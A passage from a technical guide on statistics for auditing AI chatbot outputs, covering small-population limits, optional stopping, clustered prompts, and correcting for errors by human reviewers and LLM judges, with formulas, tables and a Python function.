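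Nearly all of that width comes from the unflagged group. Reviewing all 200 flagged conversations would barely change the upper limit, but reviewing another 200 unflagged ones and finding no failures would lower Wilson's limit on the missed failures from about 730 to 250. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) measured how dividing reviews among groups affects the estimate. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, already knowing which answers were right, and grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviews, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when they took equal numbers from every group, and by 2.46 when they took numbers in proportion to group size.

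Stated confidence was often far from real accuracy in their tests, but the random draw and the weights kept the estimates unbiased. A filter with the same flaw can be used for stratifying without invalidating the audit, though it saves less effort. A drawback of proportional allocation is that a tiny group gets very few reviews. Of 150 reviews, only one or two would go to the flagged conversations, far too few to measure the filter's precision.

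### When the sample is a large part of the population

Drawing without putting conversations back hardly affects an audit of 50 out of 20,000, but it matters more for a small pilot.

Suppose the chatbot has had only 200 conversations, and reviewers draw 50 and find no failures. If K of the 200 are faulty, the chance that the draw misses them all is

$$\frac{150}{200}\times\frac{149}{199}\times\dots\times\frac{150-K+1}{200-K+1}$$

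since the first faulty conversation has 150 unread places out of 200 to occupy, the second has 149 out of 199, and so on. This is the hypergeometric model, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use for yes-or-no counts of this kind. For K = 10 the chance is 5.2%, and for K = 11 it is 3.8%. At 95% confidence, then, at most 10 of the 200 conversations are faulty. The binomial limit of 5.8% would allow 11.

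The gain is small when the sample is a quarter of the population and grows with the sample size, until reviewing all 200 outputs gives the exact number of failures. If reviewers find no failures in 100 of the 200, the upper limit is 4 failures in the whole population, while the binomial limit is 5. If they find none in 150, the upper limit is 2 instead of 3.

*Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (O'Neill, 2021) adapts Wilson's formula to a population of size N by replacing n with n(N − 1)/(N − n). Reviewing 50 of 200 conversations then counts as reviewing 66.3. If none of the 50 fails, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval falls from 7.1% to 5.5%, which means at most 10 failures among the 200 conversations. This is slightly optimistic, because the exact hypergeometric calculation at the matching one-sided confidence of 97.5% allows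 up to 12. When a review of a small population finds no failures, the hypergeometric limit is safer to publish.

None of this applies if the claim is about how the chatbot will behave in future. The 200 pilot conversations are then a sample of what the system does, so reviewing all of them still gives only 200 observations.

### Why stopping when the result looks good invalidates the interval

An auditor plans 59 reviews for a 5% limit and finds one failure. It is tempting to carry on to 93, where one failure is permitted, and if a second one turns up, to carry on to 124. Each of these plans, fixed in advance, has at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is 5%. Used one after another they have more:

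| The auditor is prepared to continue to | Chance of passing a system with a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 reviews | 4.8% |
| 93 reviews | 7.5% |
| 124 reviews | 9.3% |
| 153 reviews | 10.6% |

A reader could not distinguish the counts in the final report from those produced by a fixed plan. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) states that an ordinary confidence interval has its nominal coverage only when the number of observations is chosen beforehand. More frequent checks can make the error very large. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models and checked it 200 times as answers came in. Ordinary methods with a nominal error of 5% went wrong in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with fewer than 4% when there was a single planned check.

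Starting again with a fresh sample has the same effect. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes how lawyers searching for relevant documents sample the unread ones, resume searching if the sample contains a relevant document, and sample again until it contains none. This process tends to stop on a lucky sample. If a chatbot's failure rate stays at 5% because the developer's fixes don't work, there is a 22% chance that at least one of five separate 59-review audits finds no failures.

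Stopping early because of a failure is different. If the plan permits no failures, the first one decides the outcome, so reviewers can stop there without any risk of passing a bad system. But they should not report the observed rate at that point as an ordinary estimate, because the failure determined when they stopped.

Bayesians dispute that the reason for stopping matters. *Knowing When to Stop* relies on the principle that updated probabilities depend only on the prior and the data. That is true of those probabilities, given the prior and a random order of review. But this auditor would still have a 10.6% chance of passing a system that fails 5% of the time, as the table shows, and a regulator will probably care about that.

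The easiest remedy is to fix n in advance and review all n outputs. An auditor who wants a second chance can instead plan two looks and divide the 5% error probability between them. The system then passes with no failures in the first 72 reviews, or with at most one in the first 110. These numbers are higher than the 59 and 93 needed for a single look because a second look gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

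For somebody who wants to check after every review and stop at will, there are confidence sequences. These are series of intervals, one after each review, built so that in 95% of audits every interval in the series includes the true rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct one from a prior that they update after each observation. The interval keeps every rate whose prior density is less than 20 times its updated density. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian interval, it has the promised coverage whatever the prior, though a good guess makes it narrower. With a uniform prior and a large population, the upper limit after n clean reviews is

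$$1 - \left[20(n+1)\right]^{-1/n}$$

With no errors in 50 reviewed outputs, this upper limit is 12.9%, more than twice the exact limit of 5.8%. Getting it below 5% takes 158 reviewed outputs with no errors, compared with 59 for the exact limit.

More elaborate methods use an LLM judge to choose which outputs people should check. In tests on human votes between chatbot answers, the method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide that remains valid at any stopping time. The best rival method needed about 1,100. A random sample with a fixed size of 381 yes-or-no labels guarantees a Wilson interval no wider than that, whatever the rate. Being able to stop at any time may justify the extra labels for a company that monitors its chatbot continuously,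 but for a single audit of a few dozen or a few hundred outputs, it is better to fix the number in advance.

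## What to do when the reviewed outputs are related

An auditor learns less from ten runs of one prompt than from single runs of ten prompts. Some prompts never trigger the failure and others trigger it often, so runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results. The same is true of ten messages from one conversation. The formulas so far treat every review as independent, so their intervals are too narrow when testers write ten prompts, run each one ten times, and want to make a claim about prompts in general.

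### The design effect and the effective sample size

Statisticians call each group of related outputs a cluster. Here a cluster is one prompt with B runs. Suppose that prompt i fails in a share $p_i$ of its runs, and that p is the average of these rates over all the prompts the claim covers. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

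$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between clusters}}{\text{variance between} + \text{variance within}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation between two runs of the same prompt, ρ, is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. If one run of a prompt has failed, the chance that another run fails is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. This chance is 30.7% when p is 1% and ρ is 0.3. For a rare failure, ρ is therefore roughly the chance that the failure recurs when somebody reruns the same prompt.

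The number of failures in one cluster has a variance of Bp(1 − p) from the separate runs, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the B(B − 1) ordered pairs of runs. The total is

$$B\,p(1-p)\,[1 + \rho(B-1)]$$

Independent runs would give only the part before the square bracket. The bracket is the design effect, which *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on surveys. Dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent reviews that would be equally informative:

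$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(B-1)}$$

With 100 transcripts from 10 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the transcripts are worth about 27 independent ones. To get a Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval, the auditor puts $n_{\text{eff}}$ in place of n and $n_{\text{eff}}\,\hat{p}$ in place of x. After no failures, the upper ends of the two-sided 95% intervals are:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Wilson upper limit | Agresti-Coull upper limit |
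|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 52.6 | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 27.0 | 12.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18.2 | 17.4% | 20.5% |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 27.8% | 32.1% |

With 2 failures in the 100 transcripts, the Wilson interval is 0.55% to 7.0% if the auditor ignores the clusters and 0.22% to 15.7% if the auditor adjusts for them with ρ = 0.3. The adjustment reduces the count to 0.54 failures. SciPy's function accepts only whole numbers, so the auditor has to calculate the adjusted interval directly from the formula.

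Clusters often differ in size. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) derives a Wilson interval for this case, and its design effect amounts to replacing B with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. The plain average is reasonable if the sizes are similar. Suppose, however, that reviewers grade 100 messages from 10 conversations, with 55 messages from one conversation and 5 from each of the others. The plain average is 10, but the sum of squares divided by n is 32.5. With ρ = 0.3, using 32.5 instead of 10 reduces the effective sample size from 27 to under 10.

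#### More prompts or more runs?

The effective sample size from 10 prompts cannot exceed 10/ρ, or about 33 when ρ is 0.3, however many times the testers run each prompt. A one-sided exact 95% upper limit of 5% requires 59 independent reviews with no errors, so 10 prompts are too few at that ρ. The testers would need 39 prompts run twice each (78 reviews) or 22 prompts run ten times each (220 reviews).

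*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about estimating accuracy. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10. If new prompts are available, using them is nearly always better than repeating old ones.

### Where ρ comes from when there are few failures

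An audit that finds no failures provides no information about ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* defines the effective sample size as $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ divided by the estimated variance of $\hat{p}$, which is zero divided by zero when there are no failures. The formula with the design effect still works, but only if the auditor supplies a value for ρ.

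A single failure is not enough to estimate ρ. A common method, analysis of variance, compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. With clusters of equal size and exactly one failure, its estimate is always zero, whatever the true ρ, because one failure gives no information about whether failures occur together. With two failures in the example, the estimate is 0.11 if both came from one prompt and −0.01 if they came from different prompts. An auditor who uses these estimates will often make no correction, so with two or fewer failures, ρ has to be assumed or taken from other data.

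Published values vary a lot. Mustahsan and colleagues ran AI agents 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. They found a ρ of 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where only 6.6% of runs succeeded. On the same questions, GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.629, so a value measured on one model may not suit another. (They treat a high ρ as good news, because it means that the agent behaves consistently. For an auditor it means that repeated runs are worth less.)

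Questions that are merely related can also have a substantial ρ. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. That is a design effect of 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On two reading tests with several questions per passage, the standard errors became 1.10 and 3.05 times as large, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.09 and 0.54, using the average number of questions per passage.

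These figures describe right and wrong answers to test questions, so they are weak evidence about a rare safety failure. Failures from earlier random tests of a similar system would be a better source. Rerunning each prompt that produced one and counting how often the failure recurs gives an approximate ρ. If no such failures exist, the auditor can choose a high value of ρ before the review and publish the limit for several values, as in the table.

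The most cautious approach is to treat each prompt as one observation. If none of 10 prompts has a failure, the Wilson upper limit is 27.8%, the same as setting ρ to 1. If some runs do fail, counting every prompt with at least one failure as a failure overstates the failure rate per run. Picking one run of each prompt at random avoids this but ignores the other runs.

For a one-sided claim, the auditor can put the effective sample size into the exact formula for an audit that finds no failures. With 10 prompts, 10 runs each and a ρ of 0.3, this raises the 95% limit from 2.95% to 10.5%. The substitution is an approximation, but it is conservative here. At a true rate of 10.5%, the least favourable pattern has 28% of prompts failing in 37% of their runs and the rest never failing. Under that pattern, 3.8% of such audits would find nothing, which is below the 5% that a 95% limit allows. This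 holds only if ρ is no higher than the auditor assumed.

### Simulations with clustered data

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tested the adjusted intervals on a simulated population of 2,000 people who had each written 60 texts. A classifier labelled 90% of the texts correctly, but its accuracy varied from person to person, with a ρ of about 0.1. The simulation drew 5 to 50 people, with about 3 or 30 texts each, and repeated each setting 1,000 times.

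With about 30 texts per person, the design effect was about 3.9, and the ordinary Agresti-Coull interval covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. Even a modest correlation within clusters (ρ) greatly reduces coverage when the clusters are large.

Replacing n with the effective sample size fixed most of this, but not all. With few clusters, the estimate of the variance is itself unreliable, so the paper also tested a second adjustment that replaces z with a larger multiplier from the t distribution:

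$$n_{\text{eff}}^{*} = n_{\text{eff}}\left(\frac{z}{t_{m-1}}\right)^2$$

Here m is the number of clusters and m − 1 is the degrees of freedom. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, Agresti-Coull coverage was 0.930 without the second adjustment and 0.947 with it. Chance alone could move each figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so this comparison is not decisive, but the adjustment also helped in the other settings with about 30 texts per person. With about 3 texts per person, it made little difference to Agresti-Coull and more to Wilson when there were few people.

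For 10 prompts, t is 2.262, and the adjustment reduces the effective sample size from 27.0 to 20.3. When the review finds no failures, this raises Wilson's upper limit from 12.4% to 15.9%. The adjustment allows for a variance estimated from the sample, so it is less justified when ρ is assumed. An auditor who is unsure of ρ might reasonably keep the adjustment as a safety margin.

This function calculates the Wilson interval with either version:

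```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import norm, t

def clustered_wilson(x, sizes, rho, level=0.95, adjust_df=True):
    n = sum(sizes)
    b = sum(s**2 for s in sizes) / n
    n_eff = n / (1 + rho * (b - 1))
    q = 0.5 + level / 2
    z = norm.ppf(q)
    if adjust_df:
        n_eff *= (z / t.ppf(q, len(sizes) - 1))**2
    p = x / n
    centre = (n_eff * p + z**2 / 2) / (n_eff + z**2)
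    half = z * sqrt(n_eff * p * (1 - p) + z**2 / 4) / (n_eff + z**2)
    return max(0.0, centre - half), min(1.0, centre + half)

print(clustered_wilson(0, [10] * 10, 0.3))   # 0.0 and 0.159, after rounding
```

Bowyer and colleagues studied a different correction, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. These start from the ordinary standard error and add a term for each pair of results in the same cluster:

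$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})(s_{jc}-\bar{s})}$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is 1 or 0 for result i in cluster c, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. If results in the same cluster tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. But if the review finds no failures, every term is zero and the interval has zero width, like the ordinary Wald interval.

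In their simulations, each cluster had its own success rate, which varied widely (average ρ of about 0.6) around an overall rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. In small samples, only a Bayesian interval based on the clustered model gave the nominal coverage. Clustered standard errors did not, and neither did Wilson or Clopper-Pearson intervals that ignored the clusters. The Bayesian method starts with a uniform prior for the overall rate and a second prior for how much the clusters differ, then weights thousands of random draws from these priors by how well they fit the counts in each cluster. Its coverage stayed close to nominal when the true rates came from distributions other than the prior.

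Survey statisticians have had a frequentist method for such data since 1998, although Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of none readily available. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the manual for a standard survey program, describes Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson limits that use the effective sample size with the degrees-of-freedom adjustment. Bowyer and colleagues did not compare the Bayesian interval with these adjusted intervals, so their results do not show that it is better.

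The Bayesian interval doesn't solve the problem with audits that find no failures either. For 0 failures in 100 transcripts from 10 prompts, its upper limit is roughly 19%, close to what Wilson's formula gives for ρ = 0.6. Data with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the interval relies on the prior for it. Neither set of clustered simulations included a fixed error rate below 5%.

### When the correction should change

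Whether to correct for clusters depends on how the auditor drew the sample and what the claim covers. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that similarity within clusters is not a sufficient reason to correct for them. The usual correction is for samples that contain only a few of the clusters in the population. In one of their examples, they estimate the effect of a treatment from a simple random sample that includes members of all 100 clusters. The ordinary standard error is correct in that case, and the clustered one is 25 times as large.

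The audit of 50 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 therefore needs no correction, even if some users had several conversations. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* confirms this for rates. In its simulation, the unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage when texts were drawn directly from the whole population instead of by choosing people first.

One sample can also need two different intervals. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors checked 756 of the 3,014 annotated steps in its benchmark, which was made from 32 videos, and found 32 that needed correction. If the checked steps are a random sample, the ordinary Wilson interval for the benchmark's own error rate is 3.0% to 5.9%. A claim about how often the same annotators would make mistakes on new videos must also account for errors being related within a video, and with ρ = 0.1 the interval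 widens to about 2.3% to 7.7%.

Repeated runs raise the same choice between measuring accuracy on a fixed set of questions and estimating it for the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards agency, explains this distinction. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which ran an AI agent three times on each of 26 engineering tasks, uses both approaches. One of its methods resamples both tasks and runs. The other holds the tasks fixed and resamples only the runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score.

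If the 10 prompts are the whole population of interest, for example because a regulator has specified them, differences between prompts no longer add uncertainty. Only the variation between runs of the same prompt remains. With equal numbers of runs, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}$$

where p and ρ now describe those 10 prompts alone. The design effect is 1 − ρ, which is below one, so the ordinary interval is too wide instead of too narrow. NIST found the same for a simple average on a fixed benchmark.

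An auditor who finds no failures should not claim this gain, because the prompts might all have the same small failure rate, which would make ρ zero. The ordinary limit for 100 reviews is safe, because for a given average failure rate, finding no failures is most likely when all the prompts have the same rate. Finding none in 100 runs therefore supports an upper limit of 3.7% for those 10 prompts. For the kind of prompt they represent, the upper limit is 12.4% if ρ is 0.3 and the testers drew the 10 at random.

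## How to allow for mistakes by reviewers and automated judges

When reviewers find no failures in 50 conversations, the 5.8% limit applies only to failures those reviewers would recognise. If they overlook one failure in five, the true rate could be higher. Every interval so far has assumed that the reviewers' labels are correct, so it describes the rate of errors found. To estimate the rate of actual errors, we also need to know how often reviewers miss errors and how often they flag acceptable outputs.

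### From errors found to errors present

A reviewer's sensitivity (Se) is the share of true errors that the reviewer marks as errors. Specificity (Sp) is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer passes. If the true error rate is p, a randomly drawn output has a chance of p × Se of being an error that the reviewer catches, and a chance of (1 − p)(1 − Sp) of being a sound output that the reviewer wrongly marks. The expected rate of errors found, f, is the sum:

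$$f = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms in p gives f = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), so

$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Suppose that 1% of conversations are faulty, and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The reviewer correctly marks 0.8% of all conversations as faulty and wrongly marks another 1.98%, so fewer than a third of the marks are right. The correction recovers the true rate from the 2.78% marked: (2.78% − 2%) / 0.78 = 1%.

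If Se equals 1 − Sp, the denominator is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that such a reviewer flags true errors and sound outputs at the same rate, so the labels contain no information about p.

If the reviewer in the audit of 50 that found no failures catches 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm, then f is 0.8p, and the limit on the true rate is 5.8% / 0.8, or 7.3%. That is about 1,450 of the company's 20,000 conversations instead of 1,160.

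The 80% needs evidence too. An auditor could plant 20 known failures among the conversations and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 16, the Wilson interval for their sensitivity is 58% to 92%, and a sensitivity of 58% gives an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate. To guarantee 95% confidence, the auditor can split the 5% chance of error equally between the rate found and the sensitivity. The exact 97.5% limits are then an upper limit of 7.1% for the rate found and a lower limit of 56.3% for the sensitivity. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit of 12.6% on the failure rate. Even this is too low if the planted failures are easier to spot than real ones, and they may well be.

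False alarms, by contrast, raise the measured error rate. With a specificity of 98%, a reviewer who reads 50 sound conversations wrongly marks one of them on average, and has a 64% chance of marking at least one. An auditor who counted a single false alarm as an error would report a rate of 2% with a Wilson interval of 0.35% to 10.5%, which excludes the true rate of zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction reduces the 2% to 0%. But if the reviewer raises no false alarms, the corrected rate is negative (−2.6% if sensitivity is 80%), and the auditor has to replace it with zero.

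For a small audit, it is simpler to have a second person check every marked conversation. This takes little work when marks are rare, and it can bring specificity close to 100%. It does not improve sensitivity, because nobody rereads the conversations that the first reviewer passed.

### Sample sizes when reviewers miss failures

Mohl and colleagues planned their audit of AI agents' transcripts on this basis. They assumed that graders would confirm every apparent flaw, so specificity would be 100%, but that some flaws would go unnoticed. Each review then finds a flaw with probability p × Se, and ruling out a 5% flaw rate at 95% confidence requires enough reviews that

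$$(1 - 0.05\,Se)^n \le 0.05$$

Perfect review gives the familiar 59, a sensitivity of 80% gives the 75 or so that they planned, and 50% gives 119.

The published sample sizes for a stricter limit of 2.5% are too low, at 99 reviews with perfect sensitivity and 199 with 50% sensitivity. The formula gives 119 and 239 for that limit, and 99 and 199 for a limit of 3%, so the published numbers appear to belong to a 3% limit. An auditor who used them and found no errors could claim a limit of only 3%.

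Their five human graders read 770 transcripts while the team developed its automated scanners (language models prompted to look for flaws), and another 742 to test the scanners. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned for four kinds of flaw: the agent could see the answer, the required answer format was ambiguous, guessing could pass the task, or the agent's tools failed. The table gives the test results, with human grades as the reference. The last column is calculated with the formula above, assuming that people check every flag.

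| Flaw | Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clean scans needed to rule out 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 85 |
| Visible answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 142 |
| Ambiguous format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 239 |
| Ambiguous format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 132 |
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 63 |
| Guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 135 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 80 |
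| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 351 |

The planning assumption of 50% sensitivity for scanners, described as conservative, was too high for five of the eight combinations. The sensitivity estimates are also rough. GPT-5.4's estimate for tool failures is based on 10 confirmed cases and has a 95% interval of 42% to 100%.

It is also easy to overestimate an automated judge's sensitivity. GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 ambiguous formats that the human graders confirmed, which suggests a sensitivity of 70%. But the graders had read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, and weighting for this lowers the estimate to 25%.

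The human grades can also be wrong. Mohl and colleagues warn that graders may have missed flaws in long transcripts and difficult code, and graders often disagreed reasonably about what counted as a flaw. Mohl and colleagues assumed a human sensitivity of 80% for planning, but nobody measured it.

### An LLM judge and 60 human labels

The same arithmetic applies when a language model does the labelling, but the model can label all 20,000 conversations, so the uncertainty comes from its mistakes rather than from sampling. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, used an LLM judge to mark answers to research questions. To check 60 of its verdicts, two people marked the same answers without seeing what the judge had decided.

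| | People: wrong answer | People: correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong answer | 34 | 10 |
| Judge: correct answer | 0 | 16 |

Kim counts a correct answer as a "positive", which gives 16 true positives, 0 false positives, 34 true negatives and 10 false negatives among the 60 answers. For an error rate, an error is the positive. The judge caught all 34 errors, so its sensitivity is 100%, with a Wilson interval of 90% to 100%. It passed only 16 of the 26 correct answers, so its specificity is 62%, with a Wilson interval of 43% to 78%. The ten correct answers it rejected all used a paraphrase, an alias or an equivalent unit. Both intervals are approximate because they treat the 60 answers as a simple random sample, whereas Kim drew 12 from each of five groups.

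Suppose this judge marked 45% of a large new batch as wrong. With the estimated sensitivity and specificity, the corrected error rate is 10.6%. Keeping the sensitivity fixed, the corrected rate is 29% at one end of the specificity's interval and below zero at the other. Labelling more answers with the judge would not help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 26 correct answers in the human check.

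Other studies have had the same difficulty. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels. Its classifier was right on 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. The study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier's raw rate was below its estimated false-alarm rate of 3.2%. But the Wilson interval for that false-alarm rate is 1.1% to 9.0%, so a raw rate of 5% might also consist entirely of false alarms. The study allowed for this uncertainty by redrawing the sensitivity and specificity at random 10,000 times when it calculated its intervals.

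### Why high agreement does not make raw scores safe

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still give a different error rate. Researchers often measure this agreement and, if it is high, analyse the judge's labels as if people had produced them. Kim's judge agreed with people on 50 of 60 answers, but it put the error rate in the sample at 73%, while people put it at 57%. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa here was 0.645, which is within the "substantial" range of 0.61 to 0.80 on a widely used scale.

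In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Ian Arawjo simulated comparisons of equally good systems. A standard test should report a difference in about 5% of such comparisons. With yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.81, tests on the raw judge labels reported a difference in about 37% of them. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

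A judge can agree well with human reviewers overall and still bias a comparison between two systems, because agreement averages over all the outputs, while the comparison depends on whether the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. Suppose two chatbots each fail in 5% of conversations, and a judge catches 90% of the failures of both. If its specificity is 99% for one and 97% for the other, perhaps because it wrongly flags more long replies, it flags 5.5% and 7.4% of their conversations. With 10,000 conversations each, that difference is more than five standard errors, yet the judge's overall kappa would be 0.78.

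Arawjo also found a case in real data. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, agreement between the models' average score and human raters was 0.66, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A test on the models' uncorrected scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After a correction based on the human scores for the 120 sampled essays, p was 0.31.

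### Intervals that include the judge's mistakes

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several intervals for the Rogan-Gladen estimate treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval does not, but it relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a later version that applies Agresti and Coull's adjustment to the judge's count, and adds one right and one wrong verdict to each of the samples behind Se and Sp. The standard error, calculated from the adjusted values, is

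$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of human-labelled errors and sound outputs. The method also shifts the centre slightly. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, its coverage was close to 95% at every true accuracy that Lee and colleagues tried. Intervals from the raw judge labels almost never included the truth, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

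Suppose a judge flags 600 of the 20,000 conversations in the chatbot audit. In earlier checks, it caught 45 of 50 known failures and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 sound conversations. The corrected failure rate is (3% − 2%) / 0.88, or 1.1%, and the 95% interval is 0% to 3.0%. About 99% of the variance comes from the middle term under the square root, which reflects the check on the 200 sound conversations.

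The judge has therefore saved little work. If people had read 250 random conversations and found 3 failures, the Wilson interval would have been 0.4% to 3.5%. At a failure rate of 1.1%, they would have to read about 4,400 random conversations to collect 50 known failures.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It uses human labels to measure the judge's net error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the plain version:

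$$\hat{p}_{PPI} = \hat{f} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{judge}_j - \text{human}_j)$$

Each label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The steps for the chatbot audit are:

1. Reviewers label a random 300 of the 20,000 conversations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find 5 failures.
2. The judge labels the same 300. It flags 12, of which 4 are real failures, so it has raised 8 false alarms and missed 1 failure. Its net overcount is 7 in 300, or 2.33%.
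3. The judge labels the other 19,700 conversations and flags 591, or 3%.
4. The auditor subtracts the overcount: 3% − 2.33% = 0.67%.

The human labels alone give 5/300, or 1.67%. The two estimates differ because the judge flagged 4% of the sample but only 3% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more suspicious conversations than usual. The plain method corrects too much for this. It lowers the estimate by the full percentage point, even though only a third of the judge's flags were right. Its standard error is 1.00 percentage points, larger than the 0.74 from the human labels alone.

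A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{human} + \lambda\,(\hat{f}_{rest} - \hat{f}_{sample})$$

Here λ is about 0.33, because a flagged conversation is about 33 percentage points more likely to be a failure than an unflagged one. The estimate becomes 1.67% − 0.33 × 1%, or 1.34%, and the standard error falls to 0.64 percentage points.

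Arawjo gives a formula for what the judge is worth in human labels:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - r^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, m is the number of human labels and N is the total number of outputs. In the example r² is 0.25, so the 300 labels are worth about 400. Putting that effective sample size into Wilson's formula gives an approximate interval of 0.6% to 3.0%, compared with 0.7% to 3.8% from the human labels alone. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, and abandoning the judge if r² is below 0.2.

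That is hard to achieve when failures are rare. More than half of Kim's 60 answers were wrong, and r² was 0.48, so the judge would have been useful once its bias was corrected. At an error rate of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an r² of 0.016, and 60 human labels combined with the judge would give about the same precision as 61 human labels alone. To reach an r² of 0.4 at that error rate, a judge that catches 90% of failures needs a specificity of about 99%.

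#### When the human sample contains no failures

If a judge and human reviewers both find no failures in a sample of 50 conversations, the net overcount is zero and so is its estimated variance. Prediction-powered inference then makes no allowance for the judge's mistakes. If the judge also flags none of the other 19,950 conversations, the interval is 0% to 0%. The Wald interval has the same fault when a sample contains no failures.

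Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary conversations to the labelled sample, one a false alarm and the other a missed failure, in the spirit of Agresti and Coull. The plain method then gives an upper limit of 5.3%, still below the 7.1% that Wilson's formula gives for the 50 human labels alone. The lower limit isn't justified when the judge has flagged nothing, because the judge might be unable to detect this failure. An auditor in this position should publish the exact limit from the human reviews and leave out the judge's results.

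#### Choosing between the corrections

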